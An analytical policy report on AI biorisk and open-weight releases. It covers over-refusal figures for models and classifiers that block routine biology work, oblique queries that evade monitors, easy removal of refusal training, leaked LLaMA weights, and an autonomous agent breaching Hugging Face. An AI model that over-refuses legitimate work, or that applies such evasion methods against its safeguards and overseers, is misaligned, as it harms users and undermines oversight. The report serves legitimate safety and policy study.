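Hong's control group searched without the AI summaries that most people now see above their search results, because the researchers blocked them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that those summaries come from language models too. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting one combined answer and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces by searching. If he is right, AI summaries have already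 narrowed the gap between search and a downloaded model, at least for questions that the search company is willing to answer.

An undergraduate laboratory course can substitute for a model because it teaches the practical skills that the novices in Hong's study lacked, and it provides equipment. A patient attacker with a degree would therefore gain relatively little from a model. But a degree takes years, which makes it an unrealistic alternative for an impulsive attacker, and it puts the student among teachers and classmates who may notice something odd.

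For anyone deciding whether to withhold a model's weights, the most important alternative to a download is the hosted version, which would remain available. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, describes recent tests in which her team found open-weight models quite comparable in ability to frontier ones. The team could remove the open-weight models' safeguards easily and cheaply. If a downloaded model and a hosted one are equally capable, the download therefore mainly adds help with requests that the hosted model would refuse.

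Many open-weight models will answer high-risk biology requests without being altered first. Reflection AI gave 398 such requests to the same 13 models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77 per cent of them, Beam 65 per cent and OpenAI's gpt-oss 61 per cent. None of the other ten refused more than 36 per cent. Reflection made one of the models that refused more often, but SecureBio designed the test.

How much a downloaded model adds depends on what it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, a novice gets 5 per cent of a set of tasks right with search, 15 per cent with a hosted model that refuses some questions, and 17 per cent with a downloaded copy of the same model that no longer refuses. The downloaded model adds 12 percentage points over search but 2 over the hosted model, so supporters and opponents of restrictions can each cite an accurate figure that favours their position.

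The smaller number is the right one for deciding whether to publish weights, but only while hosted models remain that helpful to people with harmful aims. If providers improved their safeguards until a malicious user got no more from a hosted model than from search, publishing the weights would again add 12 points. The decision to publish therefore matters more as hosted models become better protected.

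Reflection compared Beam with the last alternative in the table, an earlier open-weight model called Kimi K3. Twenty participants produced plans with one of the two models, and the company found no statistically significant difference. It concluded that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Reflection acknowledges that a trial with 20 people could have detected only a very large difference.

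### Deleting a page and editing a model

Other people can also limit what a search finds later, which they can't do with a downloaded model. If scientists realise that a published paper is dangerous, the journal can withdraw it and search companies can stop showing it. Copies will survive, but a novice who doesn't know the title may never find one. Nobody can remotely delete what a downloaded model has learned from the same paper. The model may have retained little or none of the paper's content, but if it has retained it well, every successful removal from the web increases what the model adds to search.

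New discoveries appear on the web first, and a downloaded model lacks anything published after its training unless its owner supplies the text or lets it search. An owner who saved a dangerous paper before it was withdrawn could give it to the model and ask for an explanation. The provider of a hosted model could start blocking such questions the day the paper was withdrawn.

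## Whether monitoring can detect questions that hide their purpose

A provider can easily refuse an open request for help with a weapon. Oblique queries, which serve a harmful purpose but read like ordinary questions, are much harder to detect. If an attacker can get most of what they need through oblique queries, a provider that monitors every conversation will still help them, and withholding the model's weights will add little protection.

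### What a search company or model provider can see

When someone searches the web, the search company can record the words, the time, the approximate location and the results. If the person is logged in, the company can link that search to thousands of earlier ones.

The provider of a hosted model usually learns more about why someone is asking, because people tell the model what they are trying to do, paste in data and come back when something goes wrong.

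Besides relying on the model's own refusals, the provider can use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as risky and harmless. One can check each request before the model receives it, and another can check the reply before the user sees it. Staff or software can also review the whole account, including earlier conversations, payment details and links to other accounts.

| What the monitor has | What it can show about purpose | What it leaves open |
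|---|---|---|
| One search query | The subject that interests someone | The reason; a novelist, a student and an attacker may type the same words |
| A search history | How long the interest lasts and what accompanies it | What the person does away from the search engine |
| A list of everyone who searched a term | Who took an interest in a person or place before a crime | Which of them, if any, committed it |
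| A conversation with a model | The task, the user's skill and often a stated reason | Whether the stated reason is true |
| A classifier's score | How closely the text resembles known examples of risky text | Whether this user means any harm |
| An account review | The project as a whole, and sometimes the institution behind it | What the institution plans to do with the results |

### Questions that any student might ask

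In the 2023 online discussion of SecureBio's experiment with Llama 2, one critic guessed that more than 80 per cent of the relevant laboratory questions could be asked in an innocent way. One example was asking which method would show whether an experiment had worked. If the danger lies in those questions, a provider must either answer them, which also helps attackers, or refuse them and become useless to biologists.

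One of the experiment's authors thought that identity checks, together with safeguards against explicit guidance on manipulating dangerous viruses, could remove a significant part of the risk. So the two disagreed about questions that a person can't disguise. The critic doubted that an attacker's success would depend on them, and added that anyone unable to reword a question would probably fail to make a weapon anyway.

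Nobody seems to have measured the critic's 80 per cent. The last point is also weaker than it sounds, because to disguise a question well, people have to know which details matter to the answer and which ones reveal their purpose. A novice who doesn't know this has to describe the whole problem, which may reveal the purpose. Oblique wording therefore probably protects trained people better than novices.

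A long project also gives the monitor many opportunities. If a project involves ten questions that nobody could ask innocently, and a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of detecting each one, it has a 65 per cent chance of detecting at least one. This assumes the chances are independent, which they probably aren't, since someone who words one question carefully is likely to take the same care with the others.

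### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor has difficulty picking out harmful users when they are very rare. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 intend serious harm, so the base rate (the share of users with a harmful purpose) is one in a million. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful users, and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless users it wrongly flags) is 0.1 per cent. It therefore flags 90 harmful users and about 100,000 harmless ones.

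This monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the harmful users switch to questions that hide their purpose and detection falls to 10 per cent, the monitor flags 10 of them and the same 100,000 harmless users. About one flag in 10,000 is then correct, and 90 harmful users go undetected.

Reviewing account histories could improve these figures. A question about growing a virus is less suspicious from an account with two years of vaccine work than from one opened yesterday. The last two rows below assume that, among users the monitor flagged, the review keeps the flag on 80 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

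| | Open wording | Oblique wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful users flagged | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless users flagged | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Flags that are right | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Harmful users left after the review | 72 | 8 |
| Flags that are right after the review | About 1 in 15 | About 1 in 126 |

The company could then have people examine about 1,000 accounts, which would take one employee a year at two hours per account. Even reading all 100,000 original flags for ten minutes each would occupy only about eight people for a year, so a large company could afford it. The reviewers would have difficulty telling whether a query hid its purpose, because a good oblique query reads like an ordinary question to a person as well.

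A review also cannot find anyone whom the monitor never flagged. If the 100 harmful users word their questions indirectly, 90 of them never reach a reviewer. The company could make the monitor more sensitive, but it would then flag more harmless people too.

The example also overstates how well many real monitors would perform, because it applies the false alarm rate to users rather than questions. A monitor that checks each question has to be more accurate the more often people use the service. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless questions and its errors were independent, someone who asked 1,000 harmless questions a year would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

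The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. A second automatic check doesn't affect the user, but a refusal may delay a scientist by an afternoon, and a report to the police can do lasting damage. If only one in 1,100 flags is correct, a company might reasonably use the monitor to choose which accounts to check again, but not to decide whom to report.

### How models handle direct questions

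Two tests published in July 2026 show how much the wording of a request matters. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on fairly direct questions about biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts and judged that models should refuse 398 of them when asked by the general public. They judged that models should answer the other 144, which include harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Each model received each prompt ten times.

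The models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, and it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts, but many of these also answered most of the dangerous ones.

A model can become considerably stricter without refusing much ordinary science. Reflection AI's Beam refused 65 per cent of the dangerous prompts and answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5 per cent of the dangerous prompts in its first test to 73.5 per cent on 2 July, with almost no change in how it handled harmless ones. The very strictest models refuse more harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes most of their mistakes to misjudging harmless questions that are close to dangerous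 subjects.

Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous subject, which they don't name. That subject accounted for more than 40 per cent of the mistakes that the four strictest models made on dangerous prompts. A developer can repair a gap like this once it knows about it.

Refusal rates also fell without any public warning. GPT-5.5 refused 67 per cent of the dangerous prompts in the first test but 52 per cent in the July repeat, and Grok 4.20 fell from 80 to 68 per cent. Of the four models that Marshall and colleagues retested, only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed about the same. A regulator that certified a hosted model in May could have been relying on out-of-date results by July.

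### How models handle hidden hazards

Most prompts in BioTIER are direct requests for dangerous information. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 46 fictional tasks whose wording seemed ordinary, so that an agent could recognise the hazard only by analysing the accompanying biological data. It also included 61 routine tasks, adapted from published research, that often contained alarming words. One was a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which antivenom researchers might want.

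The test covered 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. These combinations refused between 1 and 62 per cent of the hidden hazards and between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hidden hazards. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both kinds of task.

Combinations that refused more of the hazards also refused more of the routine work, with a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Wintermute and colleagues conclude the safeguards were reacting to words rather than to the underlying biology. Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had analysed anything. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4 per cent.

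Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of the hidden hazards this way, compared with 13 per cent when they simply received the task. The improvement is small, and it is uncertain because the filters blocked so many tasks that the models judged only a few. It still suggests that a monitor would do better if it examined the data as well as the words.

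A provider can answer a request and still mark the account for later review, so these percentages aren't detection rates for a whole monitoring system. The routine tasks also overstate how often ordinary users would face false alarms, since most people never ask a model to work with toxins. For biologists who do, a filter that blocks 40 per cent of such tasks is a serious obstacle.

*RefusalBench* (2026) addresses the problem of wording by using sets of three prompts that describe the same task but vary the biological target and its official risk class. If a model refuses one prompt and answers another, the difference must come from the model's assessment of the target's risk. The paper argues that ranking models by refusal rate alone gives the wrong order, which makes sense because a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect safety score.

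### Classifiers that anyone can use

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can put a freely available classifier in front of it. The software company LatchBio, whose staff helped create BioSecBench-Refusal, tested six of these classifiers on 33 tasks that hid a hazard and 40 routine tasks. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76 per cent of the hazards, the most of the six, but let through only 45 per cent of the routine tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron let through 88 per cent of the routine tasks but caught only 9 per cent of the hazards.

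Mistral's Shieldstral gives each request a danger score and lets the company decide what score should trigger a block. In LatchBio's test, a randomly chosen hazard scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate task only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the classifier tends to score legitimate tasks above hazards.

Several classifiers also blocked legitimate work under unrelated categories. Llama Guard 4 labelled an Ebola diagnostic test as misuse of computer code, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled a malaria-control project as sexual content. A reviewer would learn nothing about the user's purpose from these labels.

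LatchBio's test was small and unusually hard. The classifiers had to read raw genetic data without tools for analysing it, and most of them screen for many kinds of harmful content, not just biological threats. The large providers combine several safeguards and probably do better. But a small hosting company might have little more than one of these classifiers, and would be unwise to rely on it to find a hidden biological hazard.

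### What Anthropic found on its own service

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. To its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) withholds the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

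| Research | Result of the safeguards | What stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the original request | The subject, and plans to do the work at a military institute |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The researcher could use only weaker models | The subject, and a user who concealed their location |
| Studying how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Claude wrote a full grant application in about an hour | Links between the account and a network that Anthropic had already banned |
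| Building a database of animal venoms and a system to modify them | The classifier let most of it through | Possible use for paralysing agents, and state support |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | The classifier let most of it through | Instructions to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports |

Anthropic designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so it wasn't meant to catch the venom and toxin projects. The smallpox-related grant application proposed weakening a virus, which is a normal step towards a vaccine. But the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus, and no one could tell from the request which the scientist wanted.

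In all five cases Anthropic could close the accounts without deciding what the scientists intended, because it doesn't offer its service in their regions and they had got around that restriction. A person who lived in a supported country and opened an account honestly wouldn't break that rule, so Anthropic would have to judge them by their questions. It concedes that in highly technical fields it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user".

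In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Weber's description goes further than the evidence, since Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. The five cases show that a provider can find worrying research, but not how often its suspicions are right or how much it misses.

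Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it regards as adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts, few enough for staff to examine individually, and most were ordinary civilian science. Starting with a small group of suspect institutions is much easier than searching among 100 million users, but it won't find a lone attacker with no connection to them.

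Anthropic's cases from outside biology are better evidence that account histories are useful. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes. Each request looked mundane, but the same account held briefings to the manager's director that openly described the purpose as evading European trade controls. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building surveillance software, but the safeguards worked less consistently when no single session showed the whole project.

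Looking at one account may not be enough to detect a hidden purpose. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was designing a swarm of armed drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

### Where people go after a refusal

Monitoring protects the public less if a refused user can turn to an equally capable service that does not screen requests. The researchers behind the chikungunya proposal used a platform that resold access to several companies' models. Anthropic banned the accounts associated with it in May, but the operator returned within days and later sent biology requests to more permissive models.

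The bird flu case turned out better. Anthropic's safeguards confined the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weaker models, and the company judged that they gave mainly clerical help. Monitoring worked even though the researcher was still using Claude, because the available substitutes were much worse than the restricted models, but a capable open-weight model would be a better substitute.

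The least cautious model tested by Marshall and colleagues answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts at least some of the time. They recorded whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

Anthropic concluded that providers should offer advanced biological help only to users whose identity and institution they have checked, and should keep enough data to investigate misuse. Checking users resembles the approval schemes for downloads, but keeping their data conflicts with the privacy that some customers want. Anthropic runs a service that keeps no customer data, and some of the activity around the chikungunya platform went through that service.

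### Police demands for everyone who searched a term

Search companies' records can help the police after a crime. With a keyword warrant, the police ask a company who searched for a particular term, such as the victim's address, instead of asking about a known suspect. Fortune (2026) reports that investigators have used this method to investigate a series of bombings in Texas and the assassination of a Brazilian politician.

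The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how Google responds to a warrant for searches of a particular term. Its staff search billions of daily search records for the term and collect the matches, including longer queries that contain the same words. They remove the account names and give the results to the police, who pick out the relevant entries. Google may then identify the users behind those entries, although the police sometimes need another warrant first.

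In a Colorado arson case, a keyword warrant led to five network addresses from which someone had searched for the house in the two weeks before the fire. The method worked because hardly anyone looks up a particular private house. A similar warrant for searches for a dangerous virus would identify students, doctors and people who had just read the news. A keyword warrant also requires a crime to investigate, so it can help catch someone who has released a pathogen but can't prevent the release.

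American courts disagree about how much protection search records deserve. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches and seizures by the government.

- In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the arson case, the Colorado Supreme Court held that the police had seized the suspect's search history under the Fourth Amendment, as the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, explains. The court found the warrant specific enough, even though Google had to search its whole database. It allowed the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith, according to EFF, a digital rights group that opposed the warrant.
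- In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a keyword warrant in a rape investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Pennsylvania Allows Warrantless Use of Google Searches on Person* (2025) reports the reasoning that people who make ordinary, unprotected searches have no expectation of privacy in the records. The opinion treated typing words into a search engine as a voluntary choice to share them with a company.
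- In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's location history from Google. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was valid.

The Congressional Research Service is unsure whether *Chatrie* also covers search terms. If *Chatrie* does, the reasoning in *Kurtz* will be hard to defend. None of the three cases involved conversations with an AI model, and such conversations can reveal more about a person than a list of searches. Legislators can also set limits, and Utah has already restricted keyword warrants.

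### What monitoring costs lawful users

EFF objects that a keyword warrant makes Google search the queries of about a billion people to find a handful of users. Most of the people searched will never know it happened. The harm is greater for someone who looked up an address for an innocent reason and becomes a suspect in a serious crime.

People who use hosted models may have more to lose from monitoring because they share unfinished work. Anthropic's investigators saw grant applications, experimental plans and progress reports. The company argues, perhaps rightly, that such material can give governments early warning of dangerous research. But most of the projects it found in its 30-day review were ordinary science. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because identifying them could expose them to harm, which suggests that a mistaken accusation could be damaging.

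Surveillance can also discourage people from looking things up at all. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

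Reading about terrorism is lawful, and most of the people who stopped probably had ordinary reasons to be curious. Neither study was a controlled experiment, so other events may explain part of the decline. Both also measured reactions to government surveillance, and people may react differently to a company's filter. Still, the studies suggest that monitoring also affects people with nothing to hide.

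### Whether being watched deters people

If surveillance deters lawful readers, it may also deter some people who intend harm, even those the monitor would never have noticed. A reader in the 2023 discussion made this argument against publishing weights. An expert might find an attacker's questions suspicious and alert someone, and people on a course may remember the attacker. Textbooks are safer for the attacker but take much more work. A hosted model would save that work, but its warnings remind users that someone may be watching. If a downloaded model refuses, the user can try again without consequences.

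The argument is plausible because deterrence depends on what people believe about the monitor rather than on how well it works. In the earlier example, 10 per cent detection caught 10 of the 100 harmful users. If fear of being watched made 30 of them give up before starting, it would stop three times as many people as detection did.

No study described here has measured this effect among people who plan serious violence. In both *Seymour* and *Kurtz*, someone searched Google for the victims' addresses before the crimes, although Google is widely known to keep records. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned to Claude within days of a ban. But these cases come from police files and a company's investigations, which would not include anyone who was too frightened to type the question.

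Fear of being caught probably works best on people who are impulsive, undecided or unsure how monitoring works. It should work less well on a government laboratory or a determined expert, who can ask indirect questions and have a respectable explanation ready. Deterrence, like detection, is therefore weakest against the people most able to carry out an attack.

Monitoring also deters lawful users, who are far more numerous. If the monitoring that deterred 30 harmful people also made 0.1 per cent of harmless users give up a legitimate project, that would be about 100,000 people, or more than 3,000 for each harmful person deterred. That might be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent a minor fraud.

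Supporters of withholding weights can argue that monitoring deters misuse even if classifiers never learn to recognise questions that hide their purpose. This argument fails if someone afraid of being caught can download an equally useful model. A little of the deterrent may remain for a model as large as Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent hardware to run it and could worry about leaving a record.

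## What control remains after weights have been released

A developer that gives weights only to approved people depends on all of them to keep the files private. If one copy leaks, the developer can't recall it, but websites can still refuse to host the files, and companies that rent out computers can check their customers. Any safeguards the developer built into the weights are also included in every copy.

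### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Applicants had to belong to a university, government body, civil society group or industrial laboratory, and had to accept a licence that prohibited commercial use. Vice reported that Meta promised to decide on applications "on a case-by-case basis".

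On 3 March someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that users assemble from pieces on one another's computers rather than a central server. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* called it the first time a major technology company's confidential AI model had leaked to the general public. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Such requests can work against a website, which has an owner and an address, but they don't reach copies on private computers.

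That June, US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. They complained that the model was available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office, describes the company's vetting as apparently minimal.

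The leak shows that access controls can fail within a week, but it is a single case, and Meta's controls seem to have been weak. A developer with a short list of recipients and real identity checks might keep its weights private for much longer. Larger files wouldn't add much protection. At 16 bits per weight, the largest LLaMA model was about 130 gigabytes. Kimi K3 is twelve times that size, but someone with a one-gigabit internet connection could copy it in about three and a half hours.

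### Why one missed applicant matters so much

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a model's weights and five of them intend serious harm. If reviewers have a 60 per cent chance of catching each of the five, independently of the others, their chance of catching all five is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 per cent. There is therefore about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the five receives the weights.

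| Chance of catching each harmful applicant | Average number missed | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 92% |
| 80% | 1 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 41% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 23% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 10% |

To bring the chance of admitting at least one of the five harmful applicants below 10 per cent, the reviewers must catch each one about 98 per cent of the time. They are unlikely to manage that when an applicant can invent a respectable project. The calculation also treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent. If all five applicants tell the same lie, and the reviewers either believe it every time or never do, the chance of a miss falls to 40 per cent, but all five would then get in.

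Catching each of five would-be misusers 60 per cent of the time would achieve much more for a search company than for reviewers who decide who may download a model's weights. The search company would miss two of the five on average, but those two would get only their own search results, and the company might notice a later query. Someone who receives weights can use them privately for as long as they like, so no company can catch them later. If they post the files online, the applicants whom the reviewers rejected can get the model too, as can people who never applied.

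A harmful applicant may prefer not to post the weights, since someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid attention. The leak could just as easily come from one of the 9,995 others, who might be careless, suffer a break-in or believe that everyone should have the model. If each of them received the weights and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 63 per cent. With 100 recipients it would be 1 per cent. A developer may therefore protect its weights better by shortening the list of recipients than by asking applicants harder questions, although a shorter list excludes more people who could have used the model well.

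### Altered copies and what platforms remove

Most altered models are made from weights the developer published, not from leaked ones. Users remove the model's refusals and upload the result, often to the same platform. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that users had altered with one popular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels.

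Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a free tool for removing safeguards, said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reprints the Financial Times report in which he made the claim. These figures are his own, and the download count doesn't show how many people use the models, because one person or program can download a model many times.

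Some people have lawful reasons to use models whose refusals have been removed. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police forces may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Weidmann objects that, without such models, a "very small set of entities" decides what an AI model may say. A platform that removed every altered model would inconvenience defenders as well as criminals. Hugging Face's own security team found out in July how much a model's refusal can hinder work during an emergency.

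Hugging Face's narrower content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had labelled for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that other models from the same uploader stayed up, including a second version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left similar ones up. When a rule depends on what a model is designed for, an uploader can sometimes avoid removal by changing the description without changing the weights.

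The code-sharing platform GitHub similarly prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because it considers such code educational. The tools for removing safeguards therefore remain available even when a platform deletes some of the models people make with them.

Removing models whose safeguards have already been stripped out can still hinder people with little skill. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that doing so is different from offering the result to everyone. GLM-5.3 is capable enough for that difference to matter. Anthropic found in September that the model could write a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts.

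### What happened when one site deleted 50,000 models

Users can re-upload models to another site after a host removes them. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000. Users had already begun to organise on the chat service Discord to save copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", but visitors to a separate website could look up which file was which.

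The 5,000 models that 404 Media found are at most a tenth of those Civitai deleted. The ban may have put most of the models out of easy reach, although volunteers were still uploading more and could have stored others elsewhere. But those were tens of thousands of small files, many made to depict little-known people. Far more people would be willing to keep a copy of a single powerful language model, so a takedown would probably work less well.

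Later removals were also incomplete. Hugging Face took down some tools for making sexual deepfakes after press investigations. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that many others remained, and that most of the uploaders from its previous investigation still appeared to have accounts.

Hugging Face has more power over its Spaces, demonstrations that let visitors use a model through the website. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined some of the most widely used Spaces and set up others to see what people asked for. Of the requests it monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited showed any evidence of safeguards. A platform can filter requests to a model it runs itself, much as the provider of a hosted model can, so the low figure is due more to how little Hugging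 Face and the Spaces' creators had done than to technical limits.

Other sites try to make takedowns ineffective. Pirate Face republishes open models as torrents and advertises that nobody can ever take them down. This overstates how durable torrents are, because a torrent stops working when the last person stops sharing the files, and few people will store files as large as Kimi K3's indefinitely. The claim may be nearly true for a popular model that fits on an ordinary hard drive.

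### Licence terms

Licences mainly restrain people whom the developer can find and who have something to lose. A large cloud company has to take Moonshot's commercial terms for K3 seriously, because Moonshot could sue it. Someone secretly planning an attack has no reason to worry about breach of contract.

Even a clear prohibition may have little effect on a foreign institution. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, a use the licence explicitly forbade. If the allegations are true, enforcing the licence would have required Meta to identify the users and find a court that could make them stop.

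Terms can also disappear as people alter a model and upload it again. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that re-uploaded models don't reliably keep the original's restrictions on use, so someone who downloads the third or fourth version may never learn about them. A platform could automatically attach the original terms to every model whose uploader declares that it derives from the original. This would help honest users, but uploaders could avoid it by not declaring which model they started from.

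### Tracing copies and their descendants

A platform can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. 404 Media traced the renamed Civitai models with a list of names, links and hashes that two researchers at the University of Zurich had saved. Hugging Face could compare new uploads against a similar list and block known files. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this method catches only unmodified copies.

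Tse and colleagues describe tracing methods that can still work after someone has made some changes to a model's weights. One analyses the weights to infer which earlier model the model descends from. Another, watermarking, hides a pattern in the weights so that people can identify a modified copy. Enough effort can defeat both methods, but they make anonymous misuse harder and can help investigators after an incident.

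A developer that approves each recipient could, in principle, put a different watermark in every copy of the weights. If a copy leaked, the watermark would identify its original recipient. That might make recipients more careful, but it couldn't undo the leak. The watermark would fail if several recipients compared their copies and removed the differences.

Finding out which model someone used doesn't reveal who used it, and investigators may not even know the model. The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) reported after the July attack that Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the intruder's agents ran on a hosted model or a downloaded one. The agents turned out to come from OpenAI's own testing, so OpenAI had records of what they had done. If a private group had attacked with downloaded weights, there might have been no such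 records outside the group.

Investigators may hear about private misuse only when someone talks about it. Michigan Public describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research an attack. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could also study abuse of comparable hosted models to infer what people are probably doing with downloaded ones. These inferences could warn a government about a new kind of fraud, for example, but couldn't identify a particular user.

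### Checks by companies that rent out hardware

Most people who want to run a model as large as K3 privately have to rent the hardware, so a cloud company knows who is paying. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced people and groups, because running and fine-tuning the largest models requires so much computing power and expertise. This offers some protection, but many small businesses could afford the rental price that Hyperstack reported.

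A know-your-customer check has the same weakness here as with gated downloads, because it confirms who the customer is but not what they plan to do. An ordinary software company might also rent 32 GPUs for a day. The cloud company could check the customer's files against K3's hash, but the customer may have encrypted them.

Such checks would help more if the police already suspected someone, because the cloud company could confirm what that person had rented and switch off the machines. A customer who expected this might rent from a less careful company abroad, unless export rules stopped that company from getting the necessary chips.

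The checks also depend on the model being too large to run on a machine that someone already owns. The memory a model needs depends on the number of weights and how precisely the computer stores each one. Quantisation reduces the memory needed by using fewer bits per weight, usually with some loss of accuracy.

| Number of weights | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each | What could hold the 4-bit version |
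|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One high-end GPU |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | A laptop with unusually large memory |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A server with several high-end GPUs |

The figures cover only the weights, and running a model takes some extra memory. K3's published files already use about four bits per weight, so further quantisation can't shrink it enough to fit in a laptop's memory. Even at two bits, the weights would take up about 700 gigabytes.

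Distillation could make control more difficult, because it passes on some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The smaller model will usually be worse overall, but someone with a harmful purpose may need only one narrow skill, which a small model might learn well.

Small models improve every year, so a check on rented hardware can limit access to a particular ability only until a model with that ability can run on hardware people have at home. This delay could still give software companies time to fix flaws or DNA suppliers time to improve their screening.

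### Refusals that users can remove

A safeguard inside the weights would apply on any machine, even without monitoring. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. In May 2026 the Financial Times tested it with Alice, an AI security company. According to The Irish Times, the journalists removed the safeguards from a Meta model within minutes, using no specialist hardware, and altered models answered requests about weapons, malware and child abuse. The test does not show how much people would gain by removing refusals.

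Google responded that the technique is a known problem for all open models, and a larger test supports that. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

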